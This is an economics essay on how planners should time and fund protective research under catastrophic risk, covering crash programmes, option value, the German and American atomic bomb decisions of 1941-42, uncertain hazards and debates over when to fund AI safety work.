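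Suppose a crash programme delivers the technology in 5 years instead of 20. Before costs, as the hazard rises from 1 to 10 percent, the value of the fast version rises from 14.3 to 22.9 years of u, while that of the slow version falls from 9.1 to 3.8. The most the planner should give up for the extra speed therefore rises from about 5 years of u to about 19. A report that danger has increased tenfold could thus be a good reason to cancel a slow project and fund a fast one with the same goal.

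All of this assumes that spending more makes research finish sooner. In *R&D Investment under Financial Constraints and Competition*, Lin distinguishes projects that money can speed up from projects that it can only make bigger. A drug company that hires more technicians may find the right compound sooner. A car maker with a fixed launch date may build a better car by spending more, but it won't launch the car earlier.

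In Lin's model, a firm must pay for research out of the income from its existing business and abandon the project if that income runs short. In the main numerical example, this firm spends about twice as much per year as one that can always raise more money (13.8 against 6.8). The heavier spending uses up its income faster but shortens the expected time to discovery from about five years to four, and the firm values finishing early more than lasting longer. When money cannot speed up the discovery, the firm that may run out always spends less than the other.

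The firm can also lose all its income suddenly, for instance after a product recall. When Lin raises the chance of such an event from 10 to 50 percent a year, the firm doubles its research spending, from about 14 to 28, although the project is now worth less. A more volatile income instead makes the firm spend slightly less. Spending less can delay the day when a shrinking income no longer covers the research, but it can't delay a sudden loss of income.

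A planner's catastrophe resembles the sudden disaster, so the argument for haste also applies to the planner. It should be stronger there, because the planner's gain in safety rises as the danger grows, while the firm's prize stays the same size. However, Lin assumes that discovery can come at any moment, which favours spending under danger in any case. A planner whose project needs at least 10 years, whatever the budget, has less reason to spend like Lin's firm.

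### Spending as the goal comes closer

Grossman and Shapiro ask how a firm should spread its spending over a project that requires a known amount of progress. Each extra dollar in a given year adds less progress than the one before, so with no discounting the firm should spend at a steady rate. With discounting, later dollars cost less in today's terms, so the firm should move some of the work to later years. Spending should then rise until the project is finished, just fast enough that the progress added by each year's last dollar falls at the discount rate.

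Grossman and Shapiro's result applies to a planner under a constant hazard if r + λ replaces the firm's discount rate and Δ replaces its prize. A greater hazard raises both. The higher discount rate, as already described, lowers spending at the start and raises it at the end. The larger prize raises spending at every stage, so the two effects conflict in the early years and reinforce each other near the end. In their model, spending at the moment of completion depends on the discount rate times the prize. For the planner this product is (r + λ)Δ = uλ/r, which is proportional to the hazard.

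A sensible project in a dangerous world may therefore spend little at first and heavily near the end. This pattern does not show that the planner took the danger lightly or began too slowly.

Progress is rarely this predictable. Grossman and Shapiro also study a project with several equally difficult tasks, where spending more raises the chance of completing the current task but doesn't guarantee it. The firm should spend more after each success because the prize is closer, and each completed task adds more value than the last. As with a single breakthrough, a year without success is no reason to change spending.

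That advice changes when nobody knows how much progress the project requires, because a failure can then carry information about how much work remains. If researchers are working through a short list of candidates, each failure brings them closer to the one that works, and Grossman and Shapiro find that a firm that was right to start should never quit. In other cases, failure suggests that the problem is harder than it looked. The firm may then have to scale back, and it should stop once another dollar of work is expected to return less than a dollar. If the firm was relying on a single experiment and it fails, the firm should immediately cut spending to the level suited to the longer project it now faces.

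In earlier models by Kamien and Schwartz and by Reinganum, the prize disappears on a known date, and spending rises as that date approaches, even if success is equally likely at every stage of the work. Early on, a failed month matters little because many months remain, but just before the deadline almost no chances are left. A planner who knew the date of the catastrophe would also spend more as it approached, provided that the work could still finish in time.

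### The right to stop

When the remaining work is uncertain, the planner can start without committing to finish. The right to stop after learning more has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

Suppose the hazard is 10 percent a year, the project costs 0.1 a year, and the remaining work is equally likely to take 5 years or 40. After costs, the 5-year version is worth 22.5 and the 40-year version about −0.5. The project is worth 11.0 if the planner commits to finishing either version, 11.2 if the planner can learn at the start which version it is and drop the long one, and 11.1 if the planner must work for 5 years to find out. In the last case, the planner stops if the work is unfinished after 5 years, because the remaining 35 years exceed the limit of 33 at this hazard.

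The right to stop adds little here because most of the value comes from the chance of an early finish, and a planner who commits gets that too. It matters more when an early finish is unlikely. If the chance of a 5-year finish is only 2 percent, committing to the project has a slightly negative value. But if one year of work would reveal whether the project can finish in 5 years, starting with the right to stop is worth about 0.36, nearly four times the cost of the trial year. A planner can therefore be right to fund the first year of a project while refusing to commit to the whole project.

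Uncertainty about a project's length is valuable even without the right to stop, because finishing early gains more than finishing late loses. A project certain to take 22.5 years, the average of 5 and 40, is worth only 2.0 at this hazard, less than a fifth of what the gamble is worth. Grossman and Shapiro prove more generally that a firm should always prefer a project of uncertain difficulty to one that is sure to need the same average amount of progress. The effect grows with the danger. At a hazard of only 1 percent, the gamble is worth 8.3 and the certain project 6.9. Anyone who judges research in a dangerous world by its average completion date will therefore badly undervalue it.

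More uncertainty about a project's difficulty can also make it less valuable, by delaying bad news. Grossman and Shapiro compare two projects with the same average difficulty, each with a 50 percent chance that the prize is too far away to be worth pursuing. If the prize is within reach, in the first project it is equally likely to be available immediately or at the end of a long stretch of work, while in the second it is exactly halfway along that stretch. If the prize is worth 100 and the whole stretch costs 20, the first project is worth 35 and the second 40. The second is worth more because a firm that fails finds out after spending 10 instead of 20. In a dangerous world, the planner should likewise begin with the experiments that could show a project is not worth continuing.

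Stopping is less attractive if starting again is expensive. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, considers a firm that can shut down its research and resume later, but has to pay the set-up cost again. Such costs generally make a firm slower to start and slower to quit. Weeds also finds an exception in which the firm stops even though it still expects a profit. The invention's market price fluctuates, and a firm that makes the discovery when the price is low loses the chance to sell it for more later. A planner doesn't have this reason to stop, because a protective technology that arrives earlier protects for longer. But the planner would still have to pay to reassemble a team, which is a reason not to disband one over a rise in danger that may soon pass.

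### The atomic bomb decisions of 1941 and 1942

Germany and the United States both had to decide during the Second World War whether an atomic bomb could be ready in time. For the officials who controlled funding, a weapon that arrived after the war had little value, so the end of the war was comparable to the catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect, because a bomb is not a protective breakthrough in the sense used so far and losing the war was not the end of the world.

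German Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, had run a uranium research project since 1939. According to Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, it did not ask its scientists when to expect nuclear weapons until the winter of 1941–42, after the Soviet counterattack and the American entry into the war had ended hopes of a quick victory. The scientists replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not come soon. Army Ordnance decided to continue the laboratory work but not to build the industrial plants that a bomb would need. In another account, for the Deutsches Museum, Walker adds that Army Ordnance judged that the research could not influence the outcome of the war and handed the project to a civilian agency, the Reich Research Council.

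Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, disagree with Walker about much else but give a similar account of the timing. In December 1941, as the situation in Russia worsened, an order went out to stop research unless it would produce results in time for the war, so the army gave up the uranium project.

The judgement about time was probably right. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany would have needed several bombs by the end of 1944. The American programme formally began in August 1942, after roughly three years of preparatory research, and took about three more years to produce its first four bombs. On that schedule, even a full German effort begun in early 1942 would have finished too late. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means altogether, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible,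 though unlikely, if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940.

In mid-1940, however, Germany had just defeated France and seemed to have no need of such a weapon. By the time the danger of defeat was plain, the weapon would have taken too long to develop, so the project never looked worthwhile to German officials. The same could happen to any planner who waits for clear evidence of danger before starting a long research project.

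Lead time also helps explain why Germany spent far more on the V-2 rocket than on nuclear work. Popp and colleagues put the rocket's cost at 2 billion marks and the wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million. The rocket improved on a known technology step by step, while the bomb depended on a form of energy that nobody had yet released on a large scale.

Historians disagree about how far the 1942 decision was a decision to stop. Popp and colleagues argue that there was no bomb programme to abandon, because no German scientist had worked out how a bomb would function, so officials never had a proper basis for choosing. Logan (1991), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German 'A-Bomb'*, objects that Walker's account of a considered and final verdict rests mainly on one anonymous army report. Logan argues that the German physicists greatly overestimated the difficulty of building a bomb, and quotes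 Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker admitting this. If so, Army Ordnance may have reached a defensible answer from a poor estimate of T. The case supports the claim that officials judged the work by whether it would be ready in time, but it is weak evidence that they weighed the odds well.

The Americans began with a limited commitment that left them free to stop. Earlier in 1941, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton recommended six months of intensified work. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton expected the results to show the need for a large programme but acknowledged they might show that a vigorous effort was no longer justified. By December the officials in charge had decided to go ahead. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account known as the Smyth Report, they thought the chance of having a bomb before the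 war ended was high enough to justify an "all out" effort.

Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's later book, notes that the same months were pivotal for both sides, which made opposite decisions. Germany gave the bomb a lower priority because it would be too hard to make during the war, while the Allies sped up their work because the bomb might be decisive if the war lasted long enough.

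The American effort was a crash programme in the sense used above. In May 1942 James Conant, one of its leaders, counted five methods that seemed about equally likely to succeed in producing the explosive material. Taking all five to production would commit $500 million, but the planners feared that dropping any one might cause a serious delay, and they thought Germany might be ahead. The earlier example shows why trying several methods at once can be worthwhile. If each of two independent methods has an even chance of taking 5 years or 40, trying both raises the chance of finishing in 5 years from 50 to 75 percent. At a hazard of 10 percent, this adds about 5.6 to the project's value before costs, and the second method costs at most 0.8.

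Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the American programme had become so costly and complex that stopping was out of the question. The short time left to completion was a good reason to continue, though past spending is a poor one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, so the bomb arrived too late for the threat that was the main reason for hurrying. By then the case for finishing it depended on the war with Japan.

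## What if the danger is not constant, or its size is unknown?

The limits on lead time so far assume that the hazard is the same every year and never ends, and that the planner knows its size. Few dangers are like that. The threat of a particular war may pass, an ice sheet may already have crossed the point of no return, and AI forecasters disagree by decades about when the most dangerous systems will exist. In such cases, greater danger does not always affect research the way it would if the hazard were constant.

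### Likelier and earlier

A higher constant hazard makes a catastrophe both more likely and earlier. At 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 39 percent, and if one happens in that time, it happens after 23 years on average. At 10 percent a year, the chance is 99 percent and the average is 10 years. Only the earlier date lowers the value of a slow project, which is why that value falls once a constant hazard passes a certain level.

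A danger with a fixed date separates the two effects. Suppose the catastrophe can happen only on one day, D years from now, with probability q, and the world is safe once it gets past that day. A breakthrough that arrives before D saves a future worth u/r with probability q. In today's terms the project is worth

q · e^(−rD) · u/r

if T is less than D, and nothing if T is greater.

If the danger comes in year 25 and the discount rate is the usual 2 percent, a 20-year project is worth 3.0 when q is 10 percent and 15.2 when q is 50 percent. Its value never falls as q rises, because the world is certain to last until the research is finished. With q held at 10 percent, moving the danger from year 40 to year 25 raises the project's value from 2.2 to 3.0, because the planner discounts the rescued future less. But moving the danger to year 19 cuts the value to zero, because the research would finish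 too late.

Usually the date is uncertain too. Let g be the chance that the catastrophe, if it happens at all, happens before the research is finished. Ignoring discounting, the project's value is proportional to q(1 − g). News that doubles q and raises g from 20 to 60 percent therefore leaves the value unchanged. A planner who hears that a danger has grown needs to know whether q, g or both changed. If governments seem likely to let a weapons treaty lapse in 30 years, q rises and g falls, which strengthens the case for a 20-year project. If a hostile state turns out to be two years from a weapon instead of ten, g may rise while q stays the same, which would weaken the case.

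### Danger that ends by itself

Some dangers go away without the breakthrough. A hostile government may fall, or growth may make society rich enough to pay for its own safety. Suppose a constant hazard lasts for N years and then drops to zero. A breakthrough after year N is worthless, and one in an earlier year T protects the world only for the remaining N − T years.

With the breakthrough, the world is worth u/r from year T onwards. Without it, the planner receives u a year for the rest of the dangerous period, discounted at r + λ, and then u/r if the world is still there. The difference between the two is the safety gain at arrival:

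(1 − e^(−(r+λ)(N−T))) · uλ / (r(r + λ)).

The second factor is the safety gain from removing a permanent hazard. The bracket is the share of it that remains when the danger would have ended anyway. Discounting the gain back over a 20-year lead time gives these values today:

| Hazard per year | Danger never ends | Danger ends after 50 years | Danger ends after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
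| 5% | 8.8 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At an annual hazard of 1 percent, a project loses about 40 percent of its value if the danger will end by itself in year 50. At 10 percent, the project loses almost nothing, because a world in that much danger would rarely have reached year 50 without help. So knowing that a severe danger is temporary is a poor reason to abandon research against it, unless the danger will end very soon after the research is due to finish.

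The annual hazard at which the research is worth most also rises as the dangerous period gets shorter. For a 20-year project, it is 2.3 percent if the danger is permanent, about 3.2 percent if the danger lasts 50 years and about 4.5 percent if it lasts 25. When only a few dangerous years remain after the project ends, the safety gain is roughly the number of those years multiplied by the annual hazard and the value of a safe future. The gain therefore keeps growing at levels of hazard where the gain from protection against a permanent danger would have levelled off.

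A delay also loses more value if the danger is temporary. At a hazard of 5 percent, a 20-year project that slips by one year loses about 7 percent of its value if the danger is permanent and 23 percent if the danger ends in year 25. The loss is larger in the second case because a later breakthrough protects against fewer years of danger.

### A catastrophe that may already be under way

A warming climate may commit the Greenland ice sheet to melting long before anyone can tell. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models this kind of delay. A planner controls a stock, such as total carbon emissions or the number of people infected with a virus. If the stock passes an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. The planner can't observe the trigger and learns of it only when the catastrophe arrives.

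Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet arrived. If the legacy starts at π and a triggered catastrophe arrives at rate a, then after t quiet years, with no new risks taken, it has fallen to

πe^(−at) / (πe^(−at) + 1 − π).

Suppose π is 50 percent. If the delay averages 10 years, the legacy falls to 12 percent after 20 years without a catastrophe. If the delay averages 50 years, it falls only to 40 percent. Slow catastrophes leave more time for research, but a decade without one is weak evidence that none is coming.

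In the same example, a 20-year project has a 50 percent chance of being unnecessary because nothing was triggered. With the 10-year delay, it has a 43 percent chance of coming too late and a 7 percent chance of arriving after a catastrophe has been triggered but before it happens. With the 50-year delay, the chances of these two outcomes are 16 and 34 percent. To help between the trigger and the catastrophe, the project must also be of a kind that still works after the trigger. Cleaner energy can stop the world from crossing a threshold, but it may do nothing about one already crossed. A high legacy is therefore a reason to move research from preventing the trigger to stopping or softening what follows.

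Liski and Salanié do not model that choice, but their main result depends on a similar question of whether the planner can reduce the damage before the catastrophe arrives. If reducing the stock does little to limit the damage, a higher legacy makes the planner take more risk. In their pandemic illustration, a planner who gives priority to the economy would stop the spread at an infection level of 50 if certain that nothing had been triggered, and at 110 if certain that a collapse was coming. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. It resembles the earlier case of a fixed hazard, in which a manager who cannot prevent a collapse fishes more heavily.

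If reducing the stock does limit the damage, a higher legacy makes the planner more careful. In a second example, the planner imposes a complete lockdown when infections are at 230, relaxes it as time passes without a catastrophe, and eventually lets infections return to 230. A higher starting legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level. A planner who believes a catastrophe is probably under way can therefore be right to do either more or less about it, depending on whether reducing the stock limits the damage. Research that makes it possible to reduce the damage could move society from fatalism to caution.

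Research can involve the same delay, since a discovery may go unrecognised for years. In an extension, Liski and Salanié find that the best research programme may then start, pause and start again, because the planner would rather wait to learn whether past work has succeeded than repeat it. In the earlier model, by contrast, research could succeed at any moment, and a year in which nothing happened was no reason to change spending. Danger should shorten the pauses, however, because the catastrophe may come while the planner waits.

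### When nobody knows the size of the hazard

A planner who does not know whether a catastrophe is under way is unsure whether the hazard is zero or a. Experts can also agree that a danger is real but disagree about its size. Using the average of their estimates as the hazard badly understates the chance of surviving a long project.

Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent a year. The world's chance of lasting 20 years is 82 percent at the lower hazard and 2 percent at the higher one, so its overall chance is the average of the two, 42 percent. Using the average hazard of 10.5 percent would give only 12 percent, because no single hazard in between describes both cases.

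Survival is also evidence that the hazard is low. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the planner should be about 98 percent confident that the hazard was 1 percent a year all along, and the average estimate falls from 10.5 to 1.4 percent a year. From today, the planner's chance of surviving the next year is the same as under a constant hazard of 10 percent a year. The equivalent constant hazard is 4.4 percent a year over the next 20 years and 2.4 percent over the next 50. The longer the project, the closer this equivalent hazard comes to the lowest one the planner considers possible.

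A 20-year project is worth 9.1 in the low-hazard world and 0.6 in the high-hazard one, so it is worth 4.9 to a planner who thinks them equally likely. Using the average hazard instead gives 3.4. About 94 percent of the project's value comes from the low-hazard world. A 5-year project is worth 14.3 in the low-hazard world and 15.1 in the high-hazard one, so the two worlds contribute about equally to its value.

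The planner should therefore design long research mainly for the worlds in which it can finish. If one method suits the slow, relatively safe world and another suits the dangerous one, a 20-year project should normally use the first, because the dangerous world will rarely last long enough to benefit. To judge whether the project is worth starting, the planner needs to know how likely the hazard is to be low, even when the average estimate is frighteningly high.

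### Judging by the safer worlds without assuming them

This reasoning becomes wishful thinking if the planner treats the safer world as the only possible one. The planner should be 98 percent confident of being in the safer world only after surviving the next 20 years. Today that confidence should be 50 percent, which makes the project worth 4.9 rather than 9.1.

The error can change which project the planner chooses. Suppose the alternative is a 5-year project with a 40 percent chance of working. It is worth 5.7 in the low-hazard world and 6.1 in the high-hazard one, or 5.9 on average. A planner who assumed the low hazard would choose the 20-year project, because it would be worth 9.1 and the faster project 5.7. A planner who gave both worlds their proper weight would choose the faster project, because it is worth 5.9 on average and the 20-year project 4.9. The planner should focus on the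 safer world when deciding how to run a long project, but should consider every possible world when deciding whether to fund it.

A planner also should not wait to see whether the hazard is low before starting. After 10 years without a catastrophe, the planner would be 87 percent confident that it is low, and a new 20-year project would be worth 8.0. But the chance of surviving those 10 years is only 52 percent, and the benefits would come a decade later. A plan to start in 10 years is therefore worth 3.4 today, less than the 4.9 from starting now.

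### Early work or late work

Much of the practical advice on timing comes from people who want to reduce the risk from AI. They usually assume that the danger comes at a specific time, when some very capable system arrives, but they are very uncertain about that date, which is D in the terms used above.

Ord (*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, 2014) argued for leaving most research on specific dangers until later. His main reason was what he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so early work may address the wrong danger, take the wrong approach to the right one, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

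Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting, or finding out whether the whole effort is going in the right direction, is more useful before people have spent years going in the wrong one. Self-improvement, such as training, has longer to produce benefits if it happens early. Growth in money or people compounds, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred hours of later work. Such gains could make some early work ten times as valuable as later work.

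Ord's remaining consideration is serial depth. Some research has stages that must follow one another, so adding people later cannot make up for a late start. This is the closest he comes to a fixed lead time, and the factor he was least certain of. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. But if protective research needs 20 years of successive steps, serial depth could easily outweigh nearsightedness.

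Ord's advice also depended on a forecast from a survey of AI experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. If he had forecast the danger within five years, he would have expected movement building to have little time to produce results.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted much of this but argued that early danger deserves more work than its probability alone suggests. If AI comes soon, only people working now can help, so their work would be a larger share of the total than if AI comes late, when everyone who works on the problem in the next few decades can help.

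His model compares an extra unit of work on two problems. In the "soon" case, human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in the "later" case it arrives 20 to 70 years from the time of writing. When nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how hard a problem is, going from 10 units of work to 20 should add about as much to the chance of solving it as going from 100 to 200. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total work, and one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total. The value of extra work on the soon case relative to the later case is the product of three ratios:

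- the probability of the soon case divided by that of the later case;
- the usefulness of present work for the soon case divided by its usefulness for the later case, which allows for nearsightedness;
- the total work that the later problem will receive divided by the total that the soon problem will receive.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the case where the catastrophe comes soon is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case, even though the soon case is less than a quarter as likely.

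A second model, which gives a different answer, assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent increase in all the work so far remains a 1 percent increase until the end. Crowding no longer lowers the value of early work on the later problem, because that work grows along with the field. The ratio becomes 0.22 times the amount of past work on the later problem relative to the soon one. The median estimate of that relative amount was 3, which gives a ratio of 0.66, a moderate advantage for the later case.

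Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on the soon case. That caution is justified, because only five to eight people supplied each estimate, and the first model's ratio ranges from about 0.1 when their lowest answers are combined to about 150 when their highest are. The results also depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as he acknowledges.

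The model also overstates the value of slow research if the danger comes soon, because it assumes that all present work would help and adjusts only for relevance. A project that needs 20 years contributes nothing if the danger comes in 5, however few other people are working on the problem. The argument for focusing on early danger therefore supports work that can finish early.

### How fast to spend

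Funders face a similar choice between spending money now and investing it to spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, models a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. Each year the funder can spend money on research or on influence over AI developers, or let it grow. Research and influence together make up preparedness, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness when AGI arrives. A little preparation achieves almost nothing, more achieves a lot, and then the gains level off.

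Their best guesses for yearly spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, were roughly as follows:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3 percent a year. Spending rises in every row when the danger comes earlier. It also rises with a higher discount rate for other catastrophes, because money saved for later may never be used.

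A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower if it is likely only by 2050. The S-shaped curve explains much of this difference. Steady spending on a hard problem might leave the funder on the flat lower part of the curve, so when there is time, it is better to save enough to reach the steep part.

Cook and Corlouer also considered when a funder who expects AGI soon should still save in case it comes late. They call this a wager on long timelines, and in their model it is only occasionally the best strategy. As before, the funder is basing the decision on the safer worlds, but here several conditions have to hold. The present chance of success must be low but able to rise steeply in the next few decades, the discount rate must be low, and influence must be unimportant or stay affordable. The opposite wager, in which a funder who expects AGI late spends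 fast, can make sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence soon fades or becomes expensive.

A reliable warning would also raise the model's measure of success. If funders learned that AGI was six months away and could spend 10 percent of their money in that time, the measure would be 36 percent higher than with no warning. With a year's notice and 20 percent of the money, it would be 56 percent higher. The prospect of a warning also increases the best rate of spending before it arrives.

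These percentages are hard to use as targets. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook reports giving some of them little more than five minutes' thought. One input was 20 percent annual growth in the money available. More than half of the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. With slower growth, the recommended annual spending is lower, though still more than funders were spending. The model also treats research as a stock that grows with every dollar, so it doesn't include projects that are useless until complete.

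### Planning for many possible dates

Ord returned to the question in March 2026 with his own forecast in *Broad Timelines*. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and to double the speed of scientific progress. He gave it an even chance of arriving by 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. That implies an average chance of about 6 percent a year until 2038 and less than 2 percent a year for the rest of the range. If the early rate continued, a 50-year project would have about a 6 percent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrived. Under Ord's forecast, the chance is roughly 25 percent, for the same reason that the mixture of high and low hazards favoured long projects.

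This forecast also puts about equal probability on Cotton-Barratt's two periods. If we replace his 0.22 with 1 and keep his other estimates, his first model gives a ratio of 15 to 1 in favour of the soon case and his second gives 3 to 1, so their results no longer point in opposite directions. His other estimates are surely out of date too, because far more people now work on AI safety.

Yet Ord emphasized the projects that people may be abandoning too quickly. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had (the factor 1 − g from above). He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines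 go wrong*, he adds that a loss of 20 or even 50 percent matters little for a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative.

That holds only if early and late years are otherwise equally good times to act. In a worked example on the blog Multiplier, a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, would make someone 40 percent more effective until 2036. If 15 percent of the important decisions about AI come before 2029 and 45 percent between 2029 and 2036, the degree is just worth taking. If work before 2029 also achieves three times as much as later work, because fewer people are doing it and the problem is more concrete, the degree is a clear mistake. But the degree stops being worthwhile once early work is only 1.2 times as effective, and nobody knows that ratio to within 20 percent.

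Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early work has such an advantage. If AI comes later, safety efforts have more time to grow and people understand the problem better. The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027, largely because extreme concentration of power would be less likely. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks this is plausible for experienced researchers who can start at once, but less so for funders, who would struggle to spend large sums well so quickly.

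### Quick work for early danger, slow work for late danger

The advice to prepare for early danger is compatible with the claim that early danger makes slow research useless, since they apply to different projects. A quick project is more valuable if the danger comes early, because little other work will be finished by then. A slow project is worthless in that case, but it keeps its value if the danger comes late.

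Suppose a one-off danger is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 30, and that the world will have done 10 units of safety work by the early date and 100 by the late one. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, an extra unit of quick work adds an amount proportional to 1/10 in the early case and 1/100 in the late one, or 0.055 on average. A 20-year project adds nothing in the early case, so to match quick work, it would have to yield 11 times as much progress for the same money in the late case. If the chance of the early date is only 10 percent, it would have to yield about twice as much. Slow research is a reasonable choice when early danger is unlikely or the slow method is far better. Ord's projects with 100 times the impact could meet even the 11-fold requirement, and those with 10 times the impact could come close.

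In the interview, Ord gives the example of a town beside a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, because it would have no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes late. It would be foolish to cancel the earthworks because the volcano might erupt next year, or to rely on them.

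A government can fund both, but a single researcher often can't do both and doesn't need to. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people already working at leading AI developers or in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. Each then does work they can finish in time. The planner's task is to check that the projects together cover the plausible dates, because researchers who each choose the most likely date could all end up preparing for the same one.

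## What if the breakthrough removes only part of the danger?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the breakthrough makes the world completely safe. Few real technologies would do that. A vaccine platform would not prevent nuclear war, and a reliable way to control AI systems would not stop an asteroid. Removing one danger is worth less if the remaining ones could also end everything.

### Danger from other sources

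Split the hazard λ into a, the part that the breakthrough removes, and b, the background hazard that it leaves in place. The world is worth u/(r + b) with the breakthrough and u/(r + a + b) without it, so the safety gain is

Δ = u/(r + b) − u/(r + a + b) = ua / ((r + b)(r + a + b)).

A higher background hazard b always lowers the gain, because b appears only in the denominator, where it raises both factors. The table shows the effect for a removable hazard of 1 percent a year and the usual discount rate of 2 percent. The last column uses the earlier cost of a tenth of u per year.

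| Background hazard per year | Safety gain Δ | Value today of a 20-year project | Longest project worth starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 60 years |
| 1% | 8.3 | 3.7 | 37 years |
| 5% | 1.8 | 0.36 | 11 years |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 years |

A greater background hazard, unlike a greater removable hazard, lowers both the safety gain of a slow project and its chance of finishing in time. The formula always adds the background hazard b to the discount rate r, so the planner can treat b as part of the discount rate and apply the earlier results for protective research with r + b in place of r. The impatience that Growiec and Prettner describe therefore applies to protective research, but only because of the dangers that the research doesn't remove.

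A planner can do little with a report that the world has become more dangerous without knowing which danger has grown. Suppose the total hazard rises from 1 to 6 percent a year. If only the removable part has grown, the safety gain rises from 16.7 to 37.5. If only the background hazard has grown, the gain falls to 1.8.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much background danger can matter. He takes a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in which $250 billion of spending on biosecurity lowers the risk of biological extinction in every century by 1 percent of its level. With one of their three estimates of that risk, the spending costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The model leaves out all other extinction risks. When Thorstad includes them and sets the total risk at 20 percent a century, the cost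 rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, far above his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

Thorstad's planner does not discount the future, so his formula is the one above with r set to zero, and the result is extremely sensitive to background risk. If the total risk is 1 percent a century instead of 20, the cost drops back to between $18 and $50, a 400-fold difference. For a planner who discounts at 2 percent a year, the same change in risk alters the value of removing a small danger by only about a fifth, because even 20 percent a century is just 0.2 percent a year. Background risk matters more the larger it is relative to the discount rate.

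### Defences that make each other more valuable

Removing one fatal danger lowers the total hazard, which makes defences against the other dangers more valuable. Suppose the world faces five such dangers, each with a hazard of 1 percent a year. The first defence adds 2.4 to the value of the world. The next three add 3.3, 5.0 and 8.3, and the last adds 16.7, seven times as much as the first. Because the dangers are identical, these figures are the same whichever danger is removed first.

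If each defence means giving up 6 years of u, a planner who judges them one at a time will reject them all, because each adds less than that while the other four dangers remain. Building all five means giving up 30 years of u but adds 35.7. The full programme can therefore be worthwhile even though no project in it is worthwhile alone, provided that the planner can count on all five going ahead.

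Health economists found the same pattern in individual lives. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997) argues that, because people die only once, protection against one disease is worth more to those who are likely to survive the others. A vaccine can therefore lead people to take better care of themselves in unrelated ways, and the paper reports evidence of this in data on a United Nations immunisation programme. Such a programme should then reduce total deaths by more than it reduces deaths from the target disease. *The Value of Health and Longevity* estimates that the fall in American mortality since 1970 raised the value of further progress in health by about 18 percent.

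An 18 percent increase is small compared with the sevenfold difference above. The effect is strong only when the other dangers take away much of the future, as they do in a world with a 5 percent chance of extinction every year.

### A breakthrough that removes a fixed share

Some technologies would reduce every danger at once without ending any of them. Better early warning might halve the whole hazard, for example. If the breakthrough removes a fraction f of λ, the safety gain is

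Δ = u/(r + (1 − f)λ) − u/(r + λ).

When the world becomes more dangerous, this breakthrough removes more danger but also leaves more behind. For small hazards the extra removal matters more, and for large ones the extra remainder does. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that the gain peaks at

λ = r/√(1 − f).

At a discount rate of 2 percent, the value peaks at a hazard of about 2.8 percent a year if the breakthrough removes half the danger and 6.3 percent if it removes nine-tenths. If the breakthrough removes all the danger, the value has no peak.

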